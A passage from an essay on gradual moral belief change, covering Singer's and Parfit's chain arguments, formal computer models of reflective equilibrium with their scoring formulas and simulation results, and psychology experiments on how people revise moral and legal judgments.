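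The steps may look like the puzzle about the heap of sand, in which taking away one grain never seems to stop it being a heap. An article from the Prindle Institute sets out Singer's argument in that form: no single modest donation is too demanding, but modest donations could save millions of people, and having to save all of them would be too demanding. Parfit denies that his own argument is of this kind, because each of its steps is supposed to be an improvement, while each step in the heap puzzle is supposed to make no difference. Ruth could say the same about her revisions, since each one made her beliefs more coherent.

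### Arguing backwards from the end

People who dislike the conclusion of a chain of reasoning can argue backwards from it. If the steps together imply the conclusion, and the conclusion is false, then at least one step is false. This argument is valid, and it can justify rejecting a conclusion before anyone has found the mistake.

Someone can consistently reject the conclusion of a long chain of steps while finding every step very plausible, and the more steps there are, the less she needs to doubt each one. Suppose a chain has 20 steps and she is 95.5 percent sure of each. If she thinks that at most one step is wrong, her 4.5 percent doubts add up to a 90 percent chance that there is a mistake somewhere. With only five steps, her doubts would have to average 18 percent to have the same effect.

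But she can't learn which step to reject by arguing backwards. In the mere addition argument, someone might say that A+ must be worse than A, because A+ is worse than B, and B is worse than A. Parfit replies that this "could be said against each claim", since any two of the three beliefs count against the third. He thinks we can escape the paradox only if we compare A and A+ by themselves and honestly believe that A+ is worse. He seems right, but a person who can't find the faulty step still has some reason not to act on the conclusion.

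All 20 rounds in his chain also rely on the same two ideas, so it would be odd to accept the first 13 and refuse the fourteenth without explaining what had changed. The explanation Parfit came up with is a view he calls perfectionism. Suppose that the first redistribution means the loss of Mozart's music, the next the loss of Haydn's, and so on, until people have only "muzak and potatoes". A perfectionist says that losing one of the best things in life makes the world worse, even if the people affected gain more than they lose overall. Near the end, this would mean refusing great benefits to the worst-off people to save a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*. Parfit thinks the claim is plausible only at the beginning, so a perfectionist must refuse to lose Mozart, when the world still looks splendid and refusing seems least urgent. He also worries that there is no sharp difference in value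 between Mozart and Haydn, and admits that the view sometimes seems to him "crazy". He took it seriously because he couldn't see how else to avoid the repugnant conclusion.

Someone could instead accept every step and still prefer the world at the start. She would then have to deny that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next. The usual objection is that other people could exploit her. If she pays a dollar to move from A to a second world, another to move to a third and another to return to A, she has lost three dollars and gained nothing. Carlsmith used to find this argument persuasive, but now gives it less weight because such a person can often see the trap coming and refuse to trade. Her preferences are also real, so removing the inconsistency means giving up something she may care about more than the money. He still thinks there are strong arguments against circular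 preferences, but his reply applies more widely. People often talk as if becoming more coherent required no sacrifice, and the person who has to do it may disagree.

Singer anticipated the backward argument in the case of giving. He said that his conclusion must stand, however strange it looks, unless someone rejects the principle or finds a fault in the reasoning. This is logically correct, but a strange conclusion can be a reason to doubt the principle. Singer invites readers to consult their reaction to the pond, so they can reasonably consult their reactions to other cases too.

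Travis Timmerman, in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown* (2015), agrees that calling Singer's conclusion absurd does not refute it, and looks for the step that fails. He thinks it is the step from one rescue to a lifetime of them. In his example, hackers are taking $200 from Lisa's account every five minutes until she reaches the bank. On the way she passes hundreds of ponds, each with a drowning child she could save in five minutes. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life. Under Singer's principle, she would have to keep saving children until she had little left but the basic necessities, and she would never be allowed to rebuild her life. Timmerman thinks that she must probably save a great many of them, but that she may at least once go to the bank in time to afford an evening at the theatre. Most people imagine the original pond as a once-in-a-lifetime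 emergency, so their reaction to it does not commit them to anything about Lisa.

If Timmerman is right, treating b2 and b3 alike is worth less than the example assumed. If it is worth 1 point instead of 3, Ruth accepts b2 but then has no reason to accept b3, because she would gain 1 point and lose 2. She ends up thinking that she must pay to save a distant child, but not that she must go on paying for the rest of her life. Timmerman argues only that anyone who dismisses reactions to cases like Lisa's must also dismiss the reaction to the single drowning child. He does not claim that reactions to cases like Lisa's are reliable.

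The backward argument works best for someone who can see where the chain ends before she starts. By the time Ruth has accepted b4, she may no longer find b5 strange, and to use the argument she would need to remember why she once did.

### What gets people to move

Many people never get that far. According to Timmerman, many philosophers ignore Singer's argument simply because they think morality can't be so demanding. Menachem Fisch and Yitzhak Benbaji argued in 2011 that such resistance is normal. They said that a well-worked-out position is hard to dislodge with considerations its holder would accept as legitimate, and that dislodging it usually takes a trusted critic whose objections the holder comes to hear as if they were her own.

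In *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* (2014), Elijah Millgram says that in his experience most views, including his own, don't hold up when someone criticizes them on their own terms. He thinks they survive because people have had little training in criticizing them and don't want to look at the flaws. "People balk", he writes, and he mentions Euthyphro, who isn't convinced by Socrates but leaves, saying he is late for an appointment. If Millgram is right, a chain of small steps could be a good way to change someone's views, because each step relies only on what she already believes and none is alarming enough to make her balk.

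Millgram also gives a reason why people revise their beliefs a few at a time. He imagines a scientist who loads a computer with the best textbooks and tells it to remove the inconsistencies before it does any research. The computer never finishes, because checking so many claims takes too much computation. The scientist then builds a fleet of robots, each with a single textbook. Each robot examines a few of its beliefs at a time, repairs any conflict it finds there, and moves on. Millgram intends the robots as simplified models of people. A reasoner who works like this has little choice but to judge each repair against the beliefs she holds at the time.

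Some changes of mind don't last. Millgram points to couples who come to share opinions and tastes in films but often return to their old ones after they separate. He thinks we should expect a revision to last only if the person regards it as legitimate and hasn't merely lost track of what she really thinks. His evidence is a few observations about couples, German politics and academic philosophy, rather than experiments like those psychologists have run on gradual moral change. But if he is right, drift should be hard to undo, because it consists of revisions that each seemed justified to the person who made them.

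Millgram thinks that, outside a few subjects such as grammar, a person whose views all fit together is often a crank. He therefore suggests that someone who reaches reflective equilibrium should borrow a few views from people who disagree with her, and hold them tentatively while she works out the new conflicts. Ruth, with her 15 points out of 15, would be a good candidate. The borrowed views might lead her back towards the pond or further away from it, and Millgram says that only extensive experimentation could show whether the technique is a good idea.

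## What do computer models of the process show?

A computer program can simulate a person revising her moral beliefs a thousand times from a thousand starting points, which nobody could make a real person do. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turned reflective equilibrium, the back-and-forth between judgments and principles, into rules that a computer can follow. They mainly wanted to show that the method could be stated without contradiction, since critics had suspected that it was little more than a string of metaphors. Researchers can also use the model to count how many starting beliefs a simulated agent gives up.

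### How the model scores a set of beliefs

The model contains a pool of sentences about one topic, the negation of each sentence, and a fixed list of valid arguments that connect them. An agent's commitments are the sentences it accepts, and its theory is one or more sentences from the same pool that serve as its principles. The agent never accepts both a sentence and its negation, but its commitments may still contradict one another when the arguments are taken into account. The theory must be fully consistent.

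Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives a small moral example. An agent starts with three verdicts: it is permissible to divert the runaway trolley, it is impermissible to push a man in front of it (both common views), and a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters. The example also includes the principle that you must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else. This principle implies the second and third verdicts and contradicts the first.

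The agent compares its options by a score, Z, which is a weighted sum of three measures:

Z = αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness

The three weights add up to 1, and the highest possible score is 1. In the definitions, n is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting their negations.

- Account is how well the theory fits the commitments. It equals 1 − (m/n)², where m is the total misfit. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1 to the misfit, and each sentence that the theory implies but the agent hasn't accepted adds 0.3.
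- Systematicity equals 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², where p is the number of principles and c is the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles themselves. Any theory with a single principle gets the full 1.
- Faithfulness is how far the agent's present commitments preserve the ones it began with. It equals 1 − (g/n)², where g is the number of initial commitments that the agent now denies or has simply dropped. New commitments cost nothing.

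In the trolley example, Freivogel uses weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The agent adopts the principle as its theory because this scores 0.94, while using its three verdicts as three separate principles scores 0.91. The better fit of the separate principles doesn't make up for the lost systematicity. The agent then reverses its verdict about diverting the trolley, because reversing it scores 0.99 and keeping it scores 0.97.

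The agent alternates between two steps. First it holds its commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest Z, then it holds that theory fixed and picks the commitments with the highest Z. If several options tie for the highest score, it keeps its current one if that is among them, and otherwise chooses among them at random. It stops when neither step changes anything.

Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always stops. The agent changes its theory or its commitments only when the change raises Z, so it can never return to a combination it has left, since that would require Z to fall. A finite pool allows only a finite number of combinations, so eventually no better one is within reach. The proof doesn't establish how far from its starting point the agent will be by then.

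### One start, two opposite endings

Case C, the most instructive of their examples, has seven sentences with no content. Sentence s1 implies s3, s4, s5 and not-s6. Sentence s2 implies s5, s6, s7 and not-s4, so s1 and s2 cannot both be true. The agent begins by accepting s3 through s7, which are consistent but don't support one another. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The scores in the table follow from the formulas.

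| Step | Theory | Commitments | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a theory | s2, s3 | s3, s4, s5, s6, s7 | 0.9705 |
| 2. Revise commitments | s2, s3 | not-s1, s2, s3, not-s4, s5, s6, s7 | 0.9867 |
| 3. Revise the theory | s2 | not-s1, s2, s3, not-s4, s5, s6, s7 | 0.9908 |
| 4. Revise commitments | s2 | not-s1, s2, not-s4, s5, s6, s7 | 0.9918 |
| 5 and 6. No change | s2 | as in step 4 | 0.9918 |

In step 1 the agent chooses a theory that accounts for four of its five commitments and contradicts the other, s4. In step 2 it brings its commitments into line with the theory by reversing s4 and accepting two sentences on which it previously had no view. The commitments and the theory now fit perfectly. But s3, as a principle of the theory, accounts only for itself, so the agent removes it from the principles in step 3 and stops believing it in step 4. By the end the agent has reversed one of its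 five initial commitments and dropped another.

The agent could have adopted s2 alone at the start, but that would have scored only 0.9517. Leaving s3 out of the theory raises systematicity by the same amount in step 1 as in step 3, but it lowers account less in step 3, after the agent has brought its other beliefs into line with the theory. This is because the formula for account squares the misfit, so one more unexplained commitment lowers account a good deal when the theory already fits badly and hardly at all when everything else fits. Similarly, in Ruth's chain of claims about giving, accepting b2 made sense only after she had accepted b1.

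The result also depends on chance. In step 1, a theory made up of s1 and s7 scores as well as the one made up of s2 and s3, so the agent chooses between them at random. If it chooses s1 and s7, it ends up with s1 as its only principle, having reversed s6 and dropped s7. The two possible endings contradict each other on four of the seven sentences (s1, s2, s4 and s6) and agree only on s5. Each is the best the agent could do from where it began, since no combination of theory and commitments has a higher Z.

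Philosophers call a process path dependent when its end point depends on the order in which cases, arguments or revisions arise. Here the agent considers everything at once, but a tie is enough to let it reach either end point. A small difference in its initial commitments can also determine where it ends up. In case D, the agent starts with the same commitments, except that it accepts not-s6 instead of s6. This breaks the tie, and the agent always ends up with s1.

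Beisbart and colleagues then ran two larger tests of 500 runs each. The first used random sets of initial commitments on the same seven sentences, and 95 percent of the end points were global optima, meaning that no other combination had a higher Z. The second used the starting points from their four examples with randomly varied weights, and 88 percent of the end points were global optima. In a full equilibrium, the agent also accepts exactly what its theory implies. Of the global optima, 75 percent in the first test and 65 percent in the second were full equilibria.

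The remaining runs stopped short because the agent never changes its theory and its commitments together. Freivogel (2023), in *Virtuously Circular*, a dissertation on the model, compares the possible combinations of theory and commitments to the squares of a chessboard. With these seven sentences there are about 2.5 million squares, and at each step the agent can look along only one row or one column. It may get stuck where no single move helps, although a better square exists elsewhere. Squares are ranked by the agent's own score, part of which measures closeness to its starting point. The 95 percent figure therefore measures how often the procedure reaches a top-scoring combination, which doesn't show whether the agents' moral beliefs have improved.

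### Why it matters that faithfulness looks back to the start

At every step, the model's agent compares its commitments only with the ones it started with, whereas Ruth judged each revision from the position she had most recently reached. In the terms used for gifts of money, the agent's approach is aggregative and Ruth's is iterative.

Because the formula uses squares, this tie to the start grows stronger as the agent moves away. In case C, the first lost commitment lowers faithfulness by 1/49, the second by 3/49, the third by 5/49, and so on. If the agent compared its commitments only with the latest set, each one it gave up in turn would lower faithfulness by only 1/49.

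Ruth's example shows how this affects a long chain. Each of her five revisions gained her one point of coherence. Suppose that she also loses a total of 0.15 points times the square of the number of original verdicts she has reversed. Her first three revisions then add 0.15, 0.45 and 0.75 points to this penalty, so she still makes them. The fourth would add 1.05, so she stops at b3 and keeps her other luxuries. If she applied the same penalty to each revision separately, every step would add 0.15 and she would go all the way to b5.

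The tie to the initial commitments also limits how many of them the agent can give up in total. In case C, the agent's score is 0.9705 once it has chosen its first theory, and can't fall after that. Giving up g initial commitments lowers the score by 0.1 × g²/49, so giving up four would bring it down to 0.9673 even if account and systematicity were perfect. The agent therefore can't lose more than three of its five initial commitments. Beisbart and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their formulas. A rule about the size of each step can't provide this kind of limit.

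In the dissertation, Freivogel describes faithfulness as a "non-coherentist demand" on the agent's position, but whether such a demand makes any belief foundational is a separate question. Faithfulness doesn't single out particular beliefs for protection. In case C, the agent loses either s3 and s4 or s6 and s7, depending on the coin, and its score is the same either way.

How much the tie holds the agent back depends on its weight, and sometimes a very small difference in weight changes the result. In step 4 of case C, dropping s3 raises account by 1/49 and lowers faithfulness by 3/49, so the agent drops s3 only if account has more than three times the weight of faithfulness. With account at 0.35 and faithfulness at 0.10, the agent narrowly meets this condition and drops s3. If faithfulness had a weight of 0.12 and systematicity 0.53, the agent would keep believing s3 without being able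 to derive it from its theory.

### Larger steps, smaller steps

Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, examined the model on a much larger scale. They took 200 random networks of arguments, each with 20 random sets of initial commitments, and combined them with 36 sets of weights and four versions of the model, for a total of 576,000 set-ups. Two of the versions do not square their measures of misfit, lost commitments and surplus principles, because Freivogel and Cacean saw no stated reason for squaring them.

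Without the squares, reversing an initial commitment that contradicts the theory always gains a fixed amount of account and loses a fixed amount of faithfulness, so the agent resolves every such conflict the same way. If account has more weight than faithfulness, the best states always fit the theory perfectly, however many initial commitments have to go. If faithfulness has more weight, the agent keeps every commitment it started with. Freivogel and Cacean call the border between the two a "tipping line". A fixed penalty for each revision may therefore stop drift completely or not at all, while a penalty that rises with each revision can let the agent drift part of the way.

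Freivogel and Cacean didn't run the model with a weight of zero for faithfulness, because that "breaks" it. A theory with one principle has perfect systematicity, and an agent that accepts exactly what the principle implies has perfect account. If faithfulness doesn't count, every such combination gets the maximum score, whatever the agent used to believe. Freivogel and Cacean treat this as a technical nuisance, but it also illustrates the argument about pure coherence. The agent may still end up near its starting point, because it chooses its first theory to fit its initial commitments, but staying there doesn't raise its score.

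The original model represents small revisions poorly, because its agent can rewrite all its commitments in a single step and often does so only once. Two of the versions are closer to how Ruth proceeds, because their agents can change their attitude to only one sentence at a time. These agents needed many more steps than the others to reach an end point, and they ended at a global optimum less often. With larger pools, they took even more steps and reached a global optimum even less often. A reasoner who makes only small repairs can thus cover a fair distance and still miss the best position available, because reaching it would first require a change for the worse.

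Across the simulations, the average distance between the initial and final commitments increased with the size of the pool. Freivogel and Cacean also report that the best states lie further from the start, and further from one another, as the weight of faithfulness decreases. They compare faithfulness to a force that pulls commitments back to where they began. But their measure of distance counts gaining a belief the same as losing one. In case A of the original paper, the agent starts with s3, s4 and s5 and ends with those and three more. By this measure it has moved a distance of 3, though it hasn't given up anything. Assessing drift would require separate figures for the beliefs that agents reversed, dropped and added.

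Ties were also common. In 58 percent of the set-ups there was more than one global optimum, and the average was about five. The agents that change one sentence at a time faced more ties along the way than the others, though many of their routes ended at the same point.

### Does the method change too little?

Singer and Brandt objected that reflective equilibrium mostly systematizes the prejudices people already have. Freivogel, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, tested this by comparing the model with two deliberately conservative procedures. The first, streamlining, searches for the smallest set of principles that captures the initial commitments and then accepts exactly what those principles imply. The second, "simplistic adaptation", keeps the initial commitments if they are consistent and otherwise drops one at random.

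Freivogel compared the procedures on 11,250 set-ups, made from 225 networks of arguments, 25 sets of initial commitments for each network and two combinations of weights. The three measures were how far the agent ended up from its initial commitments, how often contradictions survived and how many principles the agent needed. With one combination of weights, the model did worse than streamlining on distance and worse than simplistic adaptation at removing contradictions, and it needed about as many principles as streamlining. With the other, it did better on all three. The combinations that did well generally gave a lot of weight to account and systematicity, and so little to faithfulness.

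Freivogel concludes that the method is not too conservative, and reached a similar conclusion in a later paper, *Is Reflective Equilibrium Overly Conservative?* (2024). The results support only the weaker claim that the method need not be too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues had already pointed out that the answer depends on the weights, and simulations cannot determine which weights a moral reasoner ought to use. The verdict also depends on the scoring, since this test of conservatism gave agents credit for moving further from their initial commitments, while anyone worried about drift would count that against them.

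### Do different starting points lead to the same place?

In the paper on convergence, Freivogel asks whether agents with different initial commitments come to agree. The main simulations used 13,000 random networks of seven sentences, with two random sets of initial commitments for each. The weights were 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Freivogel had searched for weights that often lead to a full equilibrium, and counted only the runs that reached one. Freivogel reasoned that critics can't blame the method for the conclusions of agents who haven't finished applying it.

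Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium. About 77 percent of these led to only one, and the rest led to two or more, as in case C. Two agents with different starting points agreed much less often. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each agent could reach exactly one full equilibrium, 648, or 27 percent, reached the same one.

The agents did come closer together by a weaker standard than complete agreement. Two agents' commitments are compatible if someone could accept all of them without contradiction. Only 7 percent of pairs were compatible before the process, compared with 31 percent afterwards. Part of this improvement comes from agents removing contradictions among their own commitments, since random commitments are often inconsistent and an agent with inconsistent commitments isn't compatible with anyone. But 17 percent of the pairs that started out compatible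 ended up incompatible, because no simple theory covered both agents' commitments and they settled on rival theories.

Freivogel repeated the simulations with other weights, and the results differed greatly. In the table, similarity runs from 0 to 1, and the last column gives the typical number of different end points when agents start from every possible set of commitments.

| Account / systematicity / faithfulness | Pairs with the same ending | Compatible pairs, before → after | Average similarity, before → after | Different end points |
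|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 / 0.55 / 0.10 | 34% | 18% → 57% | 0.59 → 0.67 | 16 |
| 0.55 / 0.35 / 0.10 | 27% | 7% → 31% | 0.46 → 0.57 | 22 |
| 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.10 | 31% | 5% → 31% | 0.53 → 0.59 | 32 |
| 0.55 / 0.20 / 0.25 | 24% | 13% → 30% | 0.56 → 0.57 | 33 |
| 0.46 / 0.10 / 0.44 | 15% | 13% → 23% | 0.54 → 0.55 | 55 |

Agents agree most when systematicity has the most weight, and least when faithfulness does. A likely reason is that a strong preference for simple theories leaves few possible end points, so agents from many starting points have to share them. Giving faithfulness more weight keeps agents apart by holding each one near its own starting point. In this model, whatever limits drift also tends to limit agreement, so bringing people together through reflection would mean that some of them move a long way.

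### Does anything go?

A harsher version of the complaint is that reflective equilibrium could justify any view. To test this, Freivogel took 30 networks of seven sentences and ran the process from all 2,186 possible sets of initial commitments in each. In a typical network, 870 of these starting points led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different equilibria, so most sets of beliefs could not be the equilibrium a reasoner ends up with.

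The result is different for single beliefs. In all 30 networks, every sentence belonged to some equilibrium, and so did its negation. Any particular moral claim can therefore be defended as part of an equilibrium from some starting point. But a single starting point almost never leads to every claim. Only 8 of the 30,879 individual simulations had possible endings that together included every sentence and its negation.

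Freivogel takes these results to show that the charge of "anything goes" is unfair. That seems right about whole sets of beliefs, though the reduction from 870 to 22 is partly due to the small size of the networks. Seven sentences and their negations allow at most 14 theories with a single principle, and the score favours such theories. On single beliefs, Freivogel replies that people who reach very different equilibria should take their disagreement as a reason to think again. Perhaps they should, but the agents in the model can't, because they never learn what the others believe. The simulations therefore don't show whether a second round would bring them together or drive them further apart.

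### What the models leave out

The agents hold all their initial commitments equally firmly, so the model has no counterpart to the weight that kept Ruth from dropping b0. An agent that began with one deep conviction and four vague hunches would lose the conviction as readily as any one of the hunches. Beisbart and colleagues say that they could easily add weights for individual commitments, and that they left them out to limit the number of settings they had to choose. In the dissertation, Freivogel expects adding weights to be harder, because someone would have to say whether such a weight is a probability, how to determine it, and whether it may change during the process. Dellsén (2024), in *Probabilifying reflective equilibrium*, builds a different formal account around degrees of confidence, in which an agent reaches equilibrium when what she accepts is in harmony with how confident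 she is.

The simulations also contain almost no morality. Apart from small illustrations like the trolley example, the sentences have no content and a program generates the arguments at random. Real moral arguments are surely not random, and they are much larger. One reconstruction of Judith Thomson's 2008 article about trolley cases has 25 sentences. According to Freivogel and Cacean, an agent that compares every option would have to consider about 850 billion sets of commitments at each revision. Versions that revise one sentence at a time can handle larger pools, but the report covers pools of only six to nine sentences, and its authors warn against extrapolating from them.

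For the question of drift, the models' most serious omission is that their agents never encounter anything new. All the sentences and arguments are there from the beginning, and the original model's agent takes every one of them into account at every step. Freivogel notes that ties are the only source of path dependence in that model, since the agent never works through its beliefs one by one. The model therefore can't reproduce what critics describe when they say that the order of revisions can affect the outcome. Someone who hears Singer's argument about the pond at twenty and Timmerman's reply to it at fifty has had thirty years to adjust her other beliefs to the first before she considers the second, whereas the model's agent would have both from the start.

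## What happens when real people revise their moral beliefs?

People hear arguments one at a time and forget a good deal, unlike the agents in the computer models. Psychologists have run many experiments on how beliefs change under these conditions, but most of them last an hour or less.

Moral beliefs can change gradually for two different reasons. Suppose Ruth gives up chicken because eating it conflicts with what she thinks about suffering. She has revised one belief to make it cohere with another. Now suppose she takes a job in a slaughterhouse instead. The work horrifies her in the first week, and a year later she hardly notices it. She has got used to the place, which psychologists call habituation, without hearing a new argument or making her beliefs more coherent.

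Ruth's change at the slaughterhouse isn't drift, because she never revised her beliefs. So an experiment in which people get used to something is weak evidence about where revising for coherence leads. But in ordinary life, getting used to something and revising for coherence can combine. Once Ruth's horror fades, she loses a judgment that counted against treating animals as things, and a harsher principle may then fit the judgments she has left.

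### Do people adjust related beliefs until they fit?

In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) asked 54 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to act as judges in an invented lawsuit. Jack Smith, a shareholder in a software company called Quest, had posted a gloomy message about the company on an electronic bulletin board for investors. The share price collapsed, Quest went bankrupt, and it sued Smith for libel. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether the message was well founded, whether Smith had acted out of spite, and whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't.

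Before the students heard about the lawsuit, they rated their agreement with similar claims about unrelated people and companies on a scale from −5 to 5. Their opinions on the six points were largely unrelated. Only two of the 21 correlations among the six points and the eventual verdict were significantly positive, compared with 20 after the students had given their verdicts. Students who decided for Quest now tended to think that the message was unfounded, that Smith was spiteful and that the internet resembled a newspaper. Most students had at first mildly agreed with both comparisons, but afterwards those who accepted one tended to reject the other.

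The students split almost evenly over the lawsuit, with 26 deciding for Quest and 22 for Smith. (Holyoak and Simon separately analysed the six who changed sides partway through.) Yet three quarters of the students rated their confidence in the verdict at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table gives their average support for Quest's position across all the disputed points, and the figures from a second experiment, in which 19 students gave their first ratings a week before they read about the lawsuit.

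| Experiment | Verdict | Before the case | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | for Quest | 0.37 | 1.42 |
| First | for Smith | −0.20 | −1.56 |
| Second | for Quest | −0.34 | 0.94 |
| Second | for Smith | −0.30 | −1.03 |

No group moved by more than about a point and a half. But the groups moved in opposite directions, so in the first experiment people who started about half a point apart finished three points apart.

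Holyoak and Simon tested whether the students reached a verdict first and then adjusted their other opinions to fit it. They told 30 of the students to hold off on a verdict until another judge had ruled on a related case, though that ruling never came. While they waited, the students said which way they were leaning and rated the arguments again. Their ratings had already moved about as far as they were going to. Some students may have privately decided by then, but six of the 30 later changed sides, so not all the leanings were firm decisions.

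A small difference at the start may have decided which way some students went. Of the ten ratings they gave beforehand, only the one on whether the law should regulate internet communication predicted their verdict. Students who later sided with Quest averaged 1.96 on it, and those who later sided with Smith averaged −1.09. Holyoak and Simon also simulated a single reasoner as a network of claims that strengthen or weaken one another. A slight initial dislike of regulation usually grew into a firm verdict for Smith, with every argument for Smith accepted and every argument for Quest rejected. Because the simulation includes some randomness, the same network could also settle on the opposite verdict, much as a coin toss sent the agent in case C to one of two opposite endings.

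These shifts went further than consistency required. A person can consistently believe that Smith was spiteful and that his message was true. In a third experiment, 64 students read about the same lawsuit. Half learned that Smith had a record of honest concern for the companies he invested in, and half that he had a record of unscrupulous manipulation. Of those who read about the bad Smith, 78 percent decided for Quest, against 28 percent of those who read about the good one. Smith's character also influenced their views on points that had much less to do with it. On the points other than his motive, average support for Quest's position started at nearly the same level in both groups, but ended at 0.93 among students who read about the bad Smith and −0.71 among the others. The effect was clear for whether the message was true and whether it had caused the collapse. For free speech and the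 newspaper comparison, it was too weak to rule out chance when Holyoak and Simon tested each point separately.

Holyoak and Simon call such inferences "alogical", since a man's shady past is no reason to think that the internet resembles a newspaper. The students' opinions fitted together mostly in that they all favoured the same side. Philosophers who recommend revising beliefs for coherence mean something stricter, in which some beliefs give reasons for others. If people revise their moral beliefs as the students revised their opinions, they may feel that their views have become more coherent when the views have only become more one-sided.

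Most of the disputed points in the lawsuit concerned facts or law. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports the same pattern with another complex legal case. The pattern appeared whether the evidence was strong or weak, and when people switched sides, their view of the facts switched too. Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell argued in *Deontological Coherence* (2016) that ordinary people reach moral judgments in a similar way, by fitting together their beliefs about rights, duties and the facts of the case. Their article reviews earlier research and proposes a framework, but it doesn't directly test moral beliefs. It seems reasonable to expect moral beliefs to behave like the students' opinions about libel, though people probably hold many moral beliefs more firmly.

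### The fit can fade quickly

These shifts can't accumulate into a large change if they disappear as soon as the decision is over. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) tested whether such shifts last, using a choice between jobs. 28 students rated features such as a short commute or a private office, then chose between two offers, one with the better commute and office and the other with the better salary and holidays. When they chose, they rated the attractions of their preferred job higher than before and those of the other job lower. A week later, their ratings had roughly returned to their original levels. In a second experiment, with 82 students, the shift was gone within 15 minutes.

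One change did seem to last. The students had also rated, from 0 to 8, how much weight they would give each feature. The features on which their preferred job was worse had an average weight of 5.7 before they chose, 4.57 when they chose, and 4.75 a week later. With 28 people this may be due to chance, but a change like this could influence a later decision.

Simon and colleagues conclude that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand and don't feel bound by them afterwards. There are reasons to doubt that this holds for moral beliefs, though it would ease worries about drift if it did. Before the last set of ratings, the students learned that both companies had been taken over and had moved out of state, so they no longer had a choice to justify. Ruth, by contrast, has to decide about chicken every week, and her friends will ask her why she won't eat it. People also expect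 to be able to defend a change in their moral views, which they don't have to do when they come to dislike long commutes.

### How far can one case or argument move a general belief?

A surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a healthy person and sharing out the organs. Almost everyone thinks this would be wrong. Many of them also accept the principle that you should save as many lives as you can by "whatever means necessary". In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) tested whether judging the surgeon's case would make people less sure of the principle.

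In the first experiment, 195 people recruited online judged a series of short stories. One group's series ended with the surgeon case, which the other group never saw. Everyone then rated several statements, including the principle about saving the most lives, on a slider with no numbers. About six hours later, 67 of them came back and rated the principle again, without rereading the surgeon case. Among these 67, people who had judged the case agreed with the principle less than the others did, by 0.79 standard deviations immediately afterwards and 0.59 after the delay. The drop from 0.79 to 0.59 was small enough to be due to chance.

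A second experiment found the same thing. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who hadn't read about the surgeon would agree more strongly with the principle about 82 percent of the time at first, and about 80 percent six hours later. Some participants weren't asked about the principle until after the delay, and among them the difference was smaller, at 67 percent. Horne and colleagues take this to mean that people spontaneously revise a principle when they notice that it conflicts with their verdict on a case.

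They also suggest why a dilemma might work where other evidence fails. Earlier research on the death penalty had found that people are good at dismissing facts that threaten their moral views. A dilemma draws out a judgment of the person's own that conflicts with something else she believes, so she has no outside claim to dismiss.

The experiments are less conclusive than the title suggests. Nobody rated the principle before reading the stories, so Horne and colleagues inferred the revision from a difference between two groups, and we can't tell whether many people changed their views a little or a few changed them a lot. About two thirds of the participants didn't return for the second part, though their first set of ratings was similar to that of the participants who did. Someone might also agree to "whatever means necessary" without having thought of killing a healthy patient, and realize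 only when she read the surgeon's case that the words covered it. She would rate the principle lower the second time without having changed her mind about anything. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that people may have read the principle in this weaker way, but they think the stronger reading is quite plausible in the context of life and death.

The people in these experiments kept their verdict about the surgeon and lowered their confidence in the principle. They kept the belief they held most firmly, as DePaul's conservative version of the method would have them do. Ruth's firm judgment about the pond led her towards a demanding general view about giving, whereas their firm judgment about the surgeon led them away from such a view. A single case can therefore either start or interrupt a chain of claims like Ruth's, depending on which case a person thinks about.

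Arguments seem to have less effect. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, had people choose between two options in moral dilemmas and then read reasons for the option they had chosen, for the other option, or for both. People changed their decisions more often after reading only opposing reasons than after reading only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small. Most people kept their first decision whichever reasons they read, and that decision predicted the final one far better than the reasons did. People also rated the reasons for their own choice as better than those against it.

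These results don't really conflict with those of Horne and colleagues. The slider could register a slight loss of confidence, while the later experiments counted a decision as changed only if people switched options. Someone can become much less sure of a view and still act on it. Stanley and colleagues also gave participants the reasons, so participants could treat them as someone else's. People may respond differently when they have to find their own reasons, and *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports that doing so changes how they judge dilemmas.

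A loss of confidence that doesn't change a person's current decision could still contribute to drift by making later decisions easier to change. Suppose Ruth reads a good argument against buying luxuries. She keeps buying them but is less sure that she's entitled to. Stanley and colleagues' measure would show no change. But if she is still less confident when she reads the next argument, it could more easily change her decision. An experiment with one set of reasons and one final decision can't show whether this happens.

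### Does the order of cases matter?

Immediately after judging the good or the bad Smith, the students considered a second dispute, between an internet company, Infoscience, and its employees over the size of a bonus. The employees' contract tied the bonus partly to what similar local firms paid. One side compared Infoscience to the local newspaper, and the other compared it to the telephone company. Holyoak and Simon varied which side made which comparison, so a general dislike of companies would not have produced a pattern in the students' answers.

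Students tended to favour the same comparison in both cases, with a correlation of 0.45. Among those who had decided for Quest, 72 percent sided with whoever cited the newspaper in the second case, against 44 percent of those who had decided for Smith. With only 64 students, that gap could still be chance. The second dispute also depended on whether the employees or a new computer system deserved the credit for the company's profits. On this point, students who had read about the bad Smith did differ significantly from those who had read about the good one, which is odd because Smith had nothing to do with Infoscience.

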